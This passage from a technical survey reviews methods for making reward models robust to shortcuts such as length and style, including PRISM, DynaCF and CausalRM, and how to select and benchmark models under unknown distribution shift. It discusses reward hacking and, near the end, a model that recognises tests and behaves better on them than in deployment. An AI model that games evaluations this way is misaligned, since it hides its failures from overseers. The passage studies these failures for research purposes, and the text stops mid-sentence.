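These tests divide the problem in much the same way the method does, and the shifts were mild. Even after the scoring rule changed from mainly fear to mainly anger, ordinary DPO lost only four points of average accuracy. The tests also measure how a model ranks stored continuations, so they provide little evidence about what an assistant would write in a new situation.

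The best method for handling label errors depended on which labels were wrong. Jian and Yang swapped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and compared TPO's label component with rDPO and DrDPO, two methods designed for noisy preferences. When they swapped labels at random, rDPO, which assumes random errors, did best. When they swapped the labels of the pairs with the clearest preferences, DrDPO did well at low error rates and TPO did best at high ones.

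## Reward models trained to ignore length, style and other shortcuts

Distributionally robust training changes how much each comparison or label counts, but it doesn't specify which features of an answer should be rewarded. Other methods directly target shortcuts such as length and style. They penalize a reward model for using a shortcut, edit or re-pair answers so that the shortcut stops predicting the label, or split the model's internal representation so that the reward depends on only part of it.

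### From a tendency in the data to a habit in the policy

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the better one, which is the longer one in 80 pairs. The reward model can also judge the content, but it does so correctly in only 75 pairs, and equally often whether the better answer is long or short. The reward that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss then adds up two margins:

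$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 1.39 \ \text{ for being longer}, \qquad \log\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.10 \ \text{ for better-looking content}$$

When length and content favor different answers, the reward model picks the longer one. It is right on 80 of the 100 training pairs, five more than if it used content alone, but it is wrong on all 20 pairs where the shorter answer is better. On new prompts where the longer answer is better only half the time, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that used content alone would still be right 75% of the time.

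Policy training then amplifies the preference for length. Suppose two answers have equally good content and the starting model is equally likely to write either. A policy fully optimized with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ favors the longer one by $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta=1$ that is 4 to 1, the same as in the annotators' choices. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about a million to 1, and the policy also favors a longer answer with worse-looking content over a shorter one with better-looking content by about 18 to 1.

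A large reward model can memorize the 20 exceptions, which hides the problem. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes models that memorized training pairs where a simple feature, such as length or compliance, didn't predict the preferred response. On unfamiliar pairs, the models still rewarded that feature. High training accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned when to ignore length.

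*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) finds that implicit reward models, such as language models trained with DPO, rely more on superficial cues in the wording than explicit reward models do, and often generalize worse.

### Penalizing the shortcut

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize several shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, begins by measuring each suspected shortcut in every answer. A program counts the characters and calculates the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy and creativity from 0 to 10. Write $\Phi_j(y)$ for the measurement of shortcut $j$ and $m$ for the reward margin between the preferred and rejected answers. PRISM then minimizes the average over comparisons of

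$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big), \qquad K(y_w,y_l)=\sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

plus $\lambda_2$ times the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each $\Phi_j$ within a batch. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off.

The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when two answers are alike on the measured shortcuts and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it gives more weight to pairs in which the shortcuts cannot explain the annotator's choice. $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, so the subtraction changes a comparison's influence on the gradient by at most 11%. Most of any reduction in bias therefore probably comes from the correlation penalty.

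The theory behind PRISM treats operations such as lengthening an answer as a group in the mathematical sense, not a group of examples. Averaging a kernel over all these operations makes it invariant to them. But the kernel in the training loss compares measured lengths directly, so it changes whenever one answer gets longer. The theory also requires every operation to be reversible, but shortening a text loses information, so it can't be reversed.

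A reward model can also avoid the correlation penalty and still favor longer answers. The Bradley–Terry loss compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the loss, but it can change the correlation between reward and length. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 0 and 1. The correlation is exactly zero, yet for each prompt the longer answer's reward is one point higher.

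PRISM's results fit this possibility. Ye and colleagues report that its rewards have near-zero correlations with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench. This benchmark presents correct and subtly wrong answers in different styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on both. PRISM scored 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard, and five of the twelve other reward models did better on Hard. None of those twelve is an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so PRISM's effect on this gap is unknown.

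The comparison on RewardBench is fairer. Ye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 796,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. It averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. GRM, an earlier method that regularizes the model's hidden states, reached 87.0%. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.1%. Accuracy on safety rose from 87.8% to 91.1%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the correlation penalty.

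### Re-pairing and editing answers

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead makes new comparisons using answers borrowed from other prompts. An answer to the actual prompt should beat a borrowed one, however long or well formatted the borrowed one is, and two borrowed answers should tie. These comparisons weaken the link between reward and any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, so developers don't have to list those features. Ye and colleagues list RRM's RewardBench score as 84.2%, but with a different base model from PRISM's.

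Re-pairing has two weaknesses. First, a flexible model could learn to ignore length when comparing irrelevant answers but still use it when comparing relevant ones. Second, sycophancy, unlike length, depends on the prompt. An answer taken from another prompt is unlikely to agree with what this user said, so the new comparisons could even strengthen the link between agreement and reward.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit answers instead. They use the edits to find out which training comparisons depend on style:

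1. Before training, hand-written rules produce edited versions of each preferred answer. The rules remove headings and bullets, cut repetition, neutralize confident or flattering phrases, and shorten answers that are much longer than the rejected one.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions against the same rejected answer.
3. The comparison gets less weight if the edits change the margin or reverse the preference.

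With an original margin of $m$, edited margins of $m_k$ and $K$ edits, the weight is

$$w=\max(0.1,\ 1-s), \qquad s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|m-m_k|+\mu\cdot(\text{share of edits that reverse the preference})$$

If one edit lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.9, the comparison keeps a weight of 0.4.

In the 100-pair example, if every edit removes the preferred answer's length advantage and $\mu$ is zero, the 80 pairs that reward length lose weight. The 20 exceptions keep theirs because the shortening rule applies only when the preferred answer is longer. As the model relies less on length, the 80 pairs regain some weight and settle at about 0.44. The length margin falls from 1.39 to about 0.56, so content now outweighs length when the two conflict. But a policy trained at $\beta=0.1$ would still favor the longer of two equally good answers by more than 250 to 1, so halving a bias in the reward may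 do little to reduce it in the finished policy.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Accuracy on RM-Bench was as follows, with PRISM for comparison:

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
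| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 36.0 | 74.2 |
| PRISM | 90.6 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 71.0 |

(PRISM's overall figure is the one Ye and colleagues print, although its three difficulty levels average 71.3 and its four subject areas 73.1.)

DynaCF reduced dependence on style without lowering accuracy on Easy comparisons, but a large gap remained. The smaller model gained more. Its accuracy on RM-Bench's safety comparisons rose by 8.2 points, compared with 1.1 for the larger model. On RewardBench 2, a later and harder version of RewardBench, the smaller model's overall score rose by 2.6 points and the larger model's by 0.1.

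In one ablation, Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below ordinary training, because the untrained model had not yet learned any shortcut to detect. Adding the edited answers to the training set as extra comparisons lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to as little as 73.8%. The method adds about 12% overhead to training. The paper doesn't report variation between runs or include a control with random weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right comparisons.

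### Splitting the representation

PRISM and DynaCF both need a list of suspected shortcuts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a method without one, CausalRM. It converts the model's internal representation of an answer into two vectors, a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512:

- The reward depends only on the causal part.
- A second predictor tries to guess the annotators' choice from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation to make it fail.
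- A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that they keep its information between them.
- Penalties limit how much information each part can hold.

This objective does not distinguish a shortcut from quality. In the 100-pair example, length helps predict the annotators' choice, so training would remove it from the non-causal part, while the preference loss would favor keeping it in the causal part. The paper proves that the right split can be recovered under assumptions about variability, invariance and sufficiency. These assumptions have to come from outside the comparisons, since Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data alone cannot show which features are invariant.

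CausalRM nevertheless did better in experiments than this argument suggests. In one, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones had it. A reward model that normally scores 70.6% would score about 62% on this test if it always picked the answer with the phrase when only one had it. The ordinary model's score fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, and CausalRM's only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

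The ablations don't explain this result well. The limit on the causal part might have excluded the phrase, but removing that limit lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Removing the limit on the non-causal part lowered it by 6.7 points, removing the second predictor by 3.3, and removing both limits by 24.6. The phrase is also a poor stand-in for sycophancy, because it doesn't express agreement with anything the user has said.

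For mathematics, CausalRM was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Its average reward varied less with length than that of two methods explicitly designed to remove the effect of length (standard deviations across length bins were 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12). Its accuracy on five other mathematics datasets was 85.6%, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary reward model. For dialogue, it was trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and its accuracy on four other datasets was 62.3%, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary reward model.

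### When the irrelevant attribute is relevant

A correlation penalty assumes that length should not predict the reward at all. If quality has a correlation of 0.4 with length, a reward uncorrelated with length can capture at most 84% of the variance in quality, since $1-0.4^2=0.84$. Such a reward would undervalue some answers that are long because they are complete.

Editing an answer comes closer to Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature, because it compares the same content at two lengths. But an edit can also remove content. Outside mathematics and code, DynaCF accepts edits that keep as little as 55% of the original wording, so an edit could drop a caveat or a safety warning. DynaCF would then give that comparison less weight because the reward model responded to a real difference in content.

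The direction of a bias can also vary. In the CausalRM experiments, the ordinary reward models penalized longer solutions to math problems, even though a solution has to be long enough to reach its answer. A developer who expected the models to favor length would have corrected in the wrong direction.

A relevant attribute can easily end up among the shortcuts. PRISM, for example, penalizes GPT-4o's rating of how "helpful and informative" an answer is, which is close to what the reward should measure. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on identifying the relevant shortcuts.

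Some shortcuts would also be hard to think of. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* found that one of the strongest influences on memorization in the PRISM preference dataset (unrelated to the PRISM method) was which language model wrote each answer. In another dataset, it was the round of data collection the user took part in. Hand-written rules about length and formatting would not cover either of these influences.

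CausalRM and RRM could in principle handle such cases. But the direct evidence for CausalRM covers only length and a planted phrase, which the researchers could name and measure. The only evidence that it handles unnamed shortcuts is its higher accuracy on other datasets, and part of that gain may come from better judgment of content.

### Transfer between preference datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model trained on one dataset works on others with the same general purpose. It uses weak-to-strong training, which imitates people supervising a model more capable than themselves. A small model learns from human labels and then labels new comparisons, and a larger model learns from those labels. The paper uses six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The larger model trains on one dataset and is tested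 on the other two in the same category, without seeing any examples from them during training.

Success on the training dataset often failed to carry over to other datasets. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, Qwen3-8B beat its weak teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another, RAIL. SEAM, a method in which the larger model writes reasons to guide the labeling, showed the reverse pattern with Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. It beat the teacher by 9.95 and 6.25 points on the other two helpfulness datasets but scored 15.67 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3.

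Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces broadly useful pretrained features with features specific to one dataset. Their method, Anchor, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the average squared distance between the two models' hidden states on the answer. It doesn't require researchers to specify a shortcut. With training on UltraFeedback, Anchor raised the gain over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons across methods.

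Anchor doesn't guarantee transfer. Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 with Anchor still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A failure like this doesn't always show that the model learned a shortcut, because the datasets have different annotators, instructions and standards. Even if a model learned HelpSteer3's standard perfectly, its judgments could still differ from Anthropic's labels. Anchor would also preserve any misleading association the pretrained model already had.

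### Edits that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for small edits that make a reward model reverse a correct choice. In one procedure, GPT-4o reworded the parts of both answers that most affected the scores until the preference flipped, for up to 15 rounds. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, this reversed 41.0% and 37.8% of the correct choices made by two strong Skywork reward models. Adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one reversed 36.0% and 33.1%.

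These rates come from a procedure that kept trying edits until one succeeded, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording causes errors. Some edits also changed more than surface wording. In one published example, a neutral remark that the user seems to drink to calm down became one that opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to." A reasonable annotator might mark that answer down. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy on original and paraphrased answers and reports that their preferences persisted, so typical rewording may do little harm. But a policy in training is more like the search procedure, because it keeps trying new wordings and repeats the ones that score well.

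The instability study also tested a way to repair reward models without retraining them. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's hidden state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the Llama-based Skywork model, a correction learned from these features restored 81.3% of the choices reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those reversed by rewording. For added phrases that were not in the correction's training data, recovery fell to 68.7%. The method requires examples of a shortcut causing errors, but not a description of the shortcut.

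### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

CausalRM provides the most detailed evidence, because its researchers trained policies with PPO on four kinds of reward model. GoalRM trains a reward model's representation to reflect progress toward a goal, and InfoRM limits the information in a single representation without splitting it. Accuracy on the five new mathematics datasets was:

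| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on comparisons | Policy's accuracy on problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 89.6 |

CausalRM had both the most accurate reward model and the best policy, but in the other three rows, higher reward model accuracy did not consistently go with a better policy. GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model but produced a much better policy. InfoRM was almost as accurate as the ordinary model, yet its policy scored 33 points lower than the ordinary model's because it learned to write truncated solutions without a final answer in the required format. The stored comparisons probably contained few answers of that kind, so accuracy on them did not reveal this problem.

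In dialogue, where another language model judged the answers, CausalRM's policy beat the ordinary reward model's policy in 51.3% of comparisons on new datasets and lost in 16.1%. It won 31.6% and lost 17.8% of comparisons with GoalRM's policy. Two other judge models also favored CausalRM.

Higher accuracy went with better policies in the RRM and PRISM studies too. Liu, Xiong and colleagues reported that DPO policies improved when RRM labeled their training data. Ye and colleagues compared PRISM with an ordinary reward model, RRM and a method that separates length from quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, PRISM's policies had higher win rates against GPT-4, and their answers were moderate in length. Liu, Miao and colleagues did not train policies with DynaCF, and the instability study leaves policy training to future work.

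Part of PRISM's policy test also applied only weak optimization. Besides using DPO, Ye and colleagues had a model write eight answers and kept the one with the highest reward. This can make any given answer at most eight times as likely as before, whereas full optimization at $\beta=0.1$ in the 100-pair example multiplied the odds of the longer answer by about a million.

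## Choosing models and designing tests when the deployment shift is unknown

A developer who has trained several reward models or policies must choose one to release. In the 100-pair example, a reward model that followed length was 80% accurate, and one that judged only content was 75% accurate. A developer who selects by accuracy on held-out data like these would pick the model that follows length. This choice is right only if the longer answer is better in more than 75% of comparisons in deployment. More held-out data from the same source would only confirm the 80% figure.

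Any rule for choosing a model rests on an assumption about the shift. Average accuracy is a good guide if deployment has about the same mixture of inputs as training. Worst-group accuracy makes sense if the mixture may change but the groups stay the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a domain generalization algorithm as incomplete without a selection rule, and each of their three rules in DomainBed is based on a different assumption about the hidden domain.

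### Choosing without group labels

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of selection rules under subpopulation shift. They compared 20 algorithms, including ERM, group DRO, IRM, CORAL, JTT, DFR and several ways of balancing classes, on 12 datasets: six of ordinary images, two of general text, three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations, then reran the best one with three random seeds. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models.

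They repeated the comparison with group labels in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. Without any group labels, methods that need groups used the classes as groups. In that setting, worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets averaged 64.5% for group DRO, 66.2% for DFR and 59.9% for ERM. Much of the gain over ERM comes from one X-ray dataset, CheXpert. Without it, group DRO's lead falls from 4.6 points to 2.0.

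The gains also depended on the kind of shift. Retraining the classifier on balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average where the main problem was a spurious correlation, and by 11.9 where it was a rare class. Retraining made no difference where some attributes were rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data had attributes that never occurred in training. Of these cases, the last is closest to moving an assistant from chat to unfamiliar agentic tasks.

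To compare selection rules, Yang and colleagues recorded validation scores throughout training and asked when each rule would have stopped. The table gives the loss in worst-group test accuracy, in points, compared with an oracle that stops at the best moment:

| Validation score used to stop | Average over six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
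| Class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

They also cite Idrissi and colleagues, who found that choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by over 20%. When models were chosen by worst-class accuracy instead, the drop from not having group labels in validation was less than 2% on average.

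Worst-class accuracy works when the weakest group belongs to a weak class, as waterbirds on land do. It would not work for a reward model, where the two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better," and the order of the answers is arbitrary. A model that always picks the longer answer is equally accurate on both classes, so worst-class accuracy can't detect the bias. A developer would have to group the comparisons by length to find it.

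High worst-group accuracy can also mask low precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One assistant refuses 45 of them and 48 harmless requests. Another refuses 35 of them and 10 harmless ones. The first is more accurate on its worse class (90% against 70%), but only 48% of its refusals are justified, compared with 78% for the second.

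### Selecting on more than validation accuracy

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose adding a measure of how much a network's features differ between domains. Their rule picks the model with the lowest value of

$$0.8\,L_{\text{classification}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{discrepancy}}$$

on validation data, after discarding models with unusually low or high classification loss. They justify it with a theorem about the smallest possible discrepancy between seen and unseen domains. As the permitted classification loss grows, this minimum can fall or stay the same but can't rise. They read this as a trade-off, but a minimum that stays constant also satisfies the theorem, so it doesn't prove that every problem has one.

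In DomainBed, the rule chose a better model than validation accuracy did for 7 of 12 algorithms on PACS, 8 on VLCS and 9 on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. Averaged over the 12 algorithms, accuracy changed by −0.4 points on PACS, +0.5 on VLCS and +1.3 on Colored MNIST. The best accuracy on Colored MNIST was 15.6%, where guessing would score 50%. This is probably because the theorem concerns features together with labels, while the practical rule compares features alone. Red and green are about equally common in every domain of Colored MNIST, so the rule finds almost no discrepancy to penalize in a model that uses only color.

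*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, by Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), uses a condition on the features that involves the label. Their network learns one representation meant to hold in every domain and another for domain-specific information. Under their causal assumptions, the two should be statistically independent given the label and domain. They choose the model that comes closest to this independence on validation data, regardless of its accuracy.

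On Colored MNIST, the chosen model scored 53.0% in its worst domain, while IRM, group DRO and ERM models selected by validation accuracy all scored about 10%. But both the method and the selection rule differed in this comparison. With oracle selection, IRM scored 51.0% in the same domain, so most of the 43-point difference may come from selection. A model that ignored its input would score about 50% in every domain, so 53.0% is weak evidence that the network learned shape.

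A simpler proposal is to choose settings by accuracy on whole domains left out of training. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, support it with a bound on the expected loss $L_{\text{new}}$ in a new domain. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1,

$$L_{\text{new}} \le \hat L_{\text{train}} + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

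with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure how flexible the model is. Ordinary learning theory has only one such term, so the bound suggests using a simpler model, or stronger regularization, when the aim is to do well in new domains. It can't say how much stronger on a typical benchmark. At 90% confidence with three training domains, the last term alone is about 2.4, although the loss can't exceed 1. Getting that term down to 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains.

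The experiments are more informative. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed pretrained features, so they could thoroughly search the one important setting, regularization strength. Choosing it on held-out domains instead of held-out examples raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS and from 38.8% to 45.4% on Terra Incognita, and made almost no difference on VLCS (80.4% and 80.5%). Using held-out domains did lead to stronger regularization. DomainBed had found that choosing on held-out examples worked better, which Li and colleagues attribute to its search being too small for networks with many settings. A developer tuning a large policy can rarely run even as large a search as DomainBed's.

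Another option is to predict accuracy on unlabeled data from the new domain, for example from a model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations. In tests of five methods on separate categories of PACS, without such spurious correlations, the predictions were mostly good, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Developers would most want these predictions when a model relies on a shortcut, but the methods are least reliable then because the model can be confident and wrong.

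### When the test domain leaks into training

A test can also go wrong because the supposedly new domain isn't new to the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues checked whether pretraining had leaked information about the test domains. They took a network pretrained on labeled ImageNet photographs and compared retraining only its last layer with fine-tuning all of it. On Office-Home, accuracy on hidden domains was 67.9% with last-layer retraining and 65.5% with full fine-tuning, so learning more from the training domains made the network worse. On the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet photographs, full fine-tuning reached 77.1% and last-layer retraining only 45.9%.

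When Yu and colleagues used a network pretrained without labels, full fine-tuning outperformed training only the last layer on Office-Home, 57.3% to 43.4%, reversing the earlier result. They take this as evidence that ImageNet's labels had leaked information about the test domain, so they recommend comparing algorithms using pretraining without labels or no pretraining. Strong pretraining is fine for a developer who just wants an accurate system, but it makes it hard to tell whether a gain came from the training objective.

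The rankings of ten algorithms changed when the protocol switched to a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels and, on the larger datasets, to two test domains at a time. RSC rose from seventh to second, Fishr fell from third to eighth, and Group DRO fell from eighth to last. SWAD, which averages weights along a training run, stayed first. Rankings after training from scratch agreed better with rankings under the new pretraining (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 for two architectures) than with rankings under labeled pretraining (0.26). These correlations are very uncertain with only ten algorithms, and most of the scores were within two points of each other.

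Tuning is the other way test information can leak, since even a researcher who avoids oracle selection may have picked the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results. Yu and colleagues show that a single set of hyperparameters is harder to fit to several test domains at once than to one. On one half of NICO++, an image dataset with varied backgrounds, oracle selection gained 1.26 points over ordinary validation with one test domain and 0.72 with three. On the other half, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

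Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their pretraining text may include the test. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased human conversations. They also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of finished models.

### Tests in which the shortcut still works

Even a test with no leaks may favor a model that relies on a shortcut. Suppose one model classifies digits by shape and is right 75% of the time, while another classifies them by color and is right 85% of the time in training. If color matches the label in 80% of test images, the distribution has shifted, but the color model still scores five points higher. The shape model scores higher only if color matches the label in less than 75% of test images.

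Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on spurious features. Across models, accuracy on these benchmarks' test domains tends to rise with accuracy on the training distribution, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that this strong positive correlation should disappear under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks still show it. ERM's strong results on those benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that it avoids spurious features, and a robust method that fails to beat ERM there may still reduce reliance on such features.

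*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* considers a test suitable if the misleading correlation reverses or becomes weak enough. Colored MNIST meets this condition by construction. For real data, the ICLR version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once.

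Models with higher training-distribution accuracy can do better on a whole test set but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets where this reversal occurs and found coherent ones, sometimes over half of the test set. A search like this will find some subsets by chance, so a developer should confirm them on models not used in the search.

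### Do reward benchmarks predict the policy?

Reward models add another step between the test and the behavior that matters. The usual benchmark measures how often a reward model ranks the best of several stored answers first. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the performance of policies trained with them, which casts doubt on developers' hope that a higher score means a better policy.

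Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to better predict how well reward models choose answers on other tests. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

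The scores predicted policy quality much less well when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. Their tests mostly measured mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following, so even the correlation of 0.87 isn't evidence about honesty or safe behavior in new situations.

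A benchmark closer to the final task can predict policy performance better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. Developers can only choose such a benchmark if they know what the deployment will require, so this doesn't help them prepare for an unknown shift.

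Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation for the weak link. Ranking accuracy counts every error equally, but a policy learns only from answers it is likely to write. In their simplest model, the score (logit) that determines how likely an answer is grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 70% of the time, a mediocre one 28% and an excellent one 2%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16, so the rate is 0.095 for the mediocre answer and 0.017 for the excellent one. Training mostly reinforces mediocrity at first. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer 0, its rate becomes slightly negative, and the excellent answer's rises to 0.020. The error helps, though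 a benchmark might count it against the reward model.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on answers the policy rarely writes do little harm. The proof assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, and it requires those answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs. It therefore gives little assurance about a shortcut that is rare at first but could spread during a long run. Their new metrics, which weight errors by how harmful they are likely to be, usually predicted policy performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

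### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, as AI judges do. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

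The two reward models differed more in their reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder answer but cites its bulleted list. On RewardBench 2, the reasons behind 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Training on correct choices alone raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

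Lai and colleagues scored reward models on RewardBench 2, counting a choice as correct only if its reasons matched too. This score had a correlation of 0.92 with policy performance, compared with 0.38 for plain accuracy. The paper describes policies trained with seven reward models, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.6 to 0.99 and −0.5 to 0.9, so the advantage is promising but uncertain. The written reasons may also differ from what determined the choice.

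The study used Gemini-3-Pro both to write the reference explanations and to judge whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini-3-Pro also had the lowest mismatch rate on RewardBench 2, at 1.7%, but it had the advantage of being compared with its own explanations. The researchers checked its judgments against human annotators, which doesn't remove that advantage.

Judge bias matters most when the judge and the reward model rely on the same shortcut. If an AI judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a policy that has learned only to pad its answers will beat its baseline by 20 points. *EnGRICH* (2026) shows how to reduce this risk. It trained policies with four reward models, keeping the prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget the same, and scored the results with evaluators independent of all four. Independent evaluators can still favor longer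 answers, as the reward models may, so a developer should also compare answers of similar length and have people judge a sample.

A model that recognizes tests may behave better on them than in deployment, and no judge can fix this. In group-robust training terms, "this is a test" becomes a spurious feature that predicts which behavior will earn approval. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test prompts and behaves well on all of them, but misbehaves on 10% of the prompts it takes for real use. Its failure rate will be 2% on the test and 10% in deployment. If the model recognizes every test prompt, the group of unrecognized prompts is empty, so neither more examples nor worst-group reporting will reveal the failure. Building tests from real, logged tasks should help, as should checking whether behavior changes when a test is made more or less obvious.

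### Small groups and noisy minimums

Worst-group results often rest on few examples. If a model is right on 80% of a group's inputs and the test has 50 of them, the standard error is

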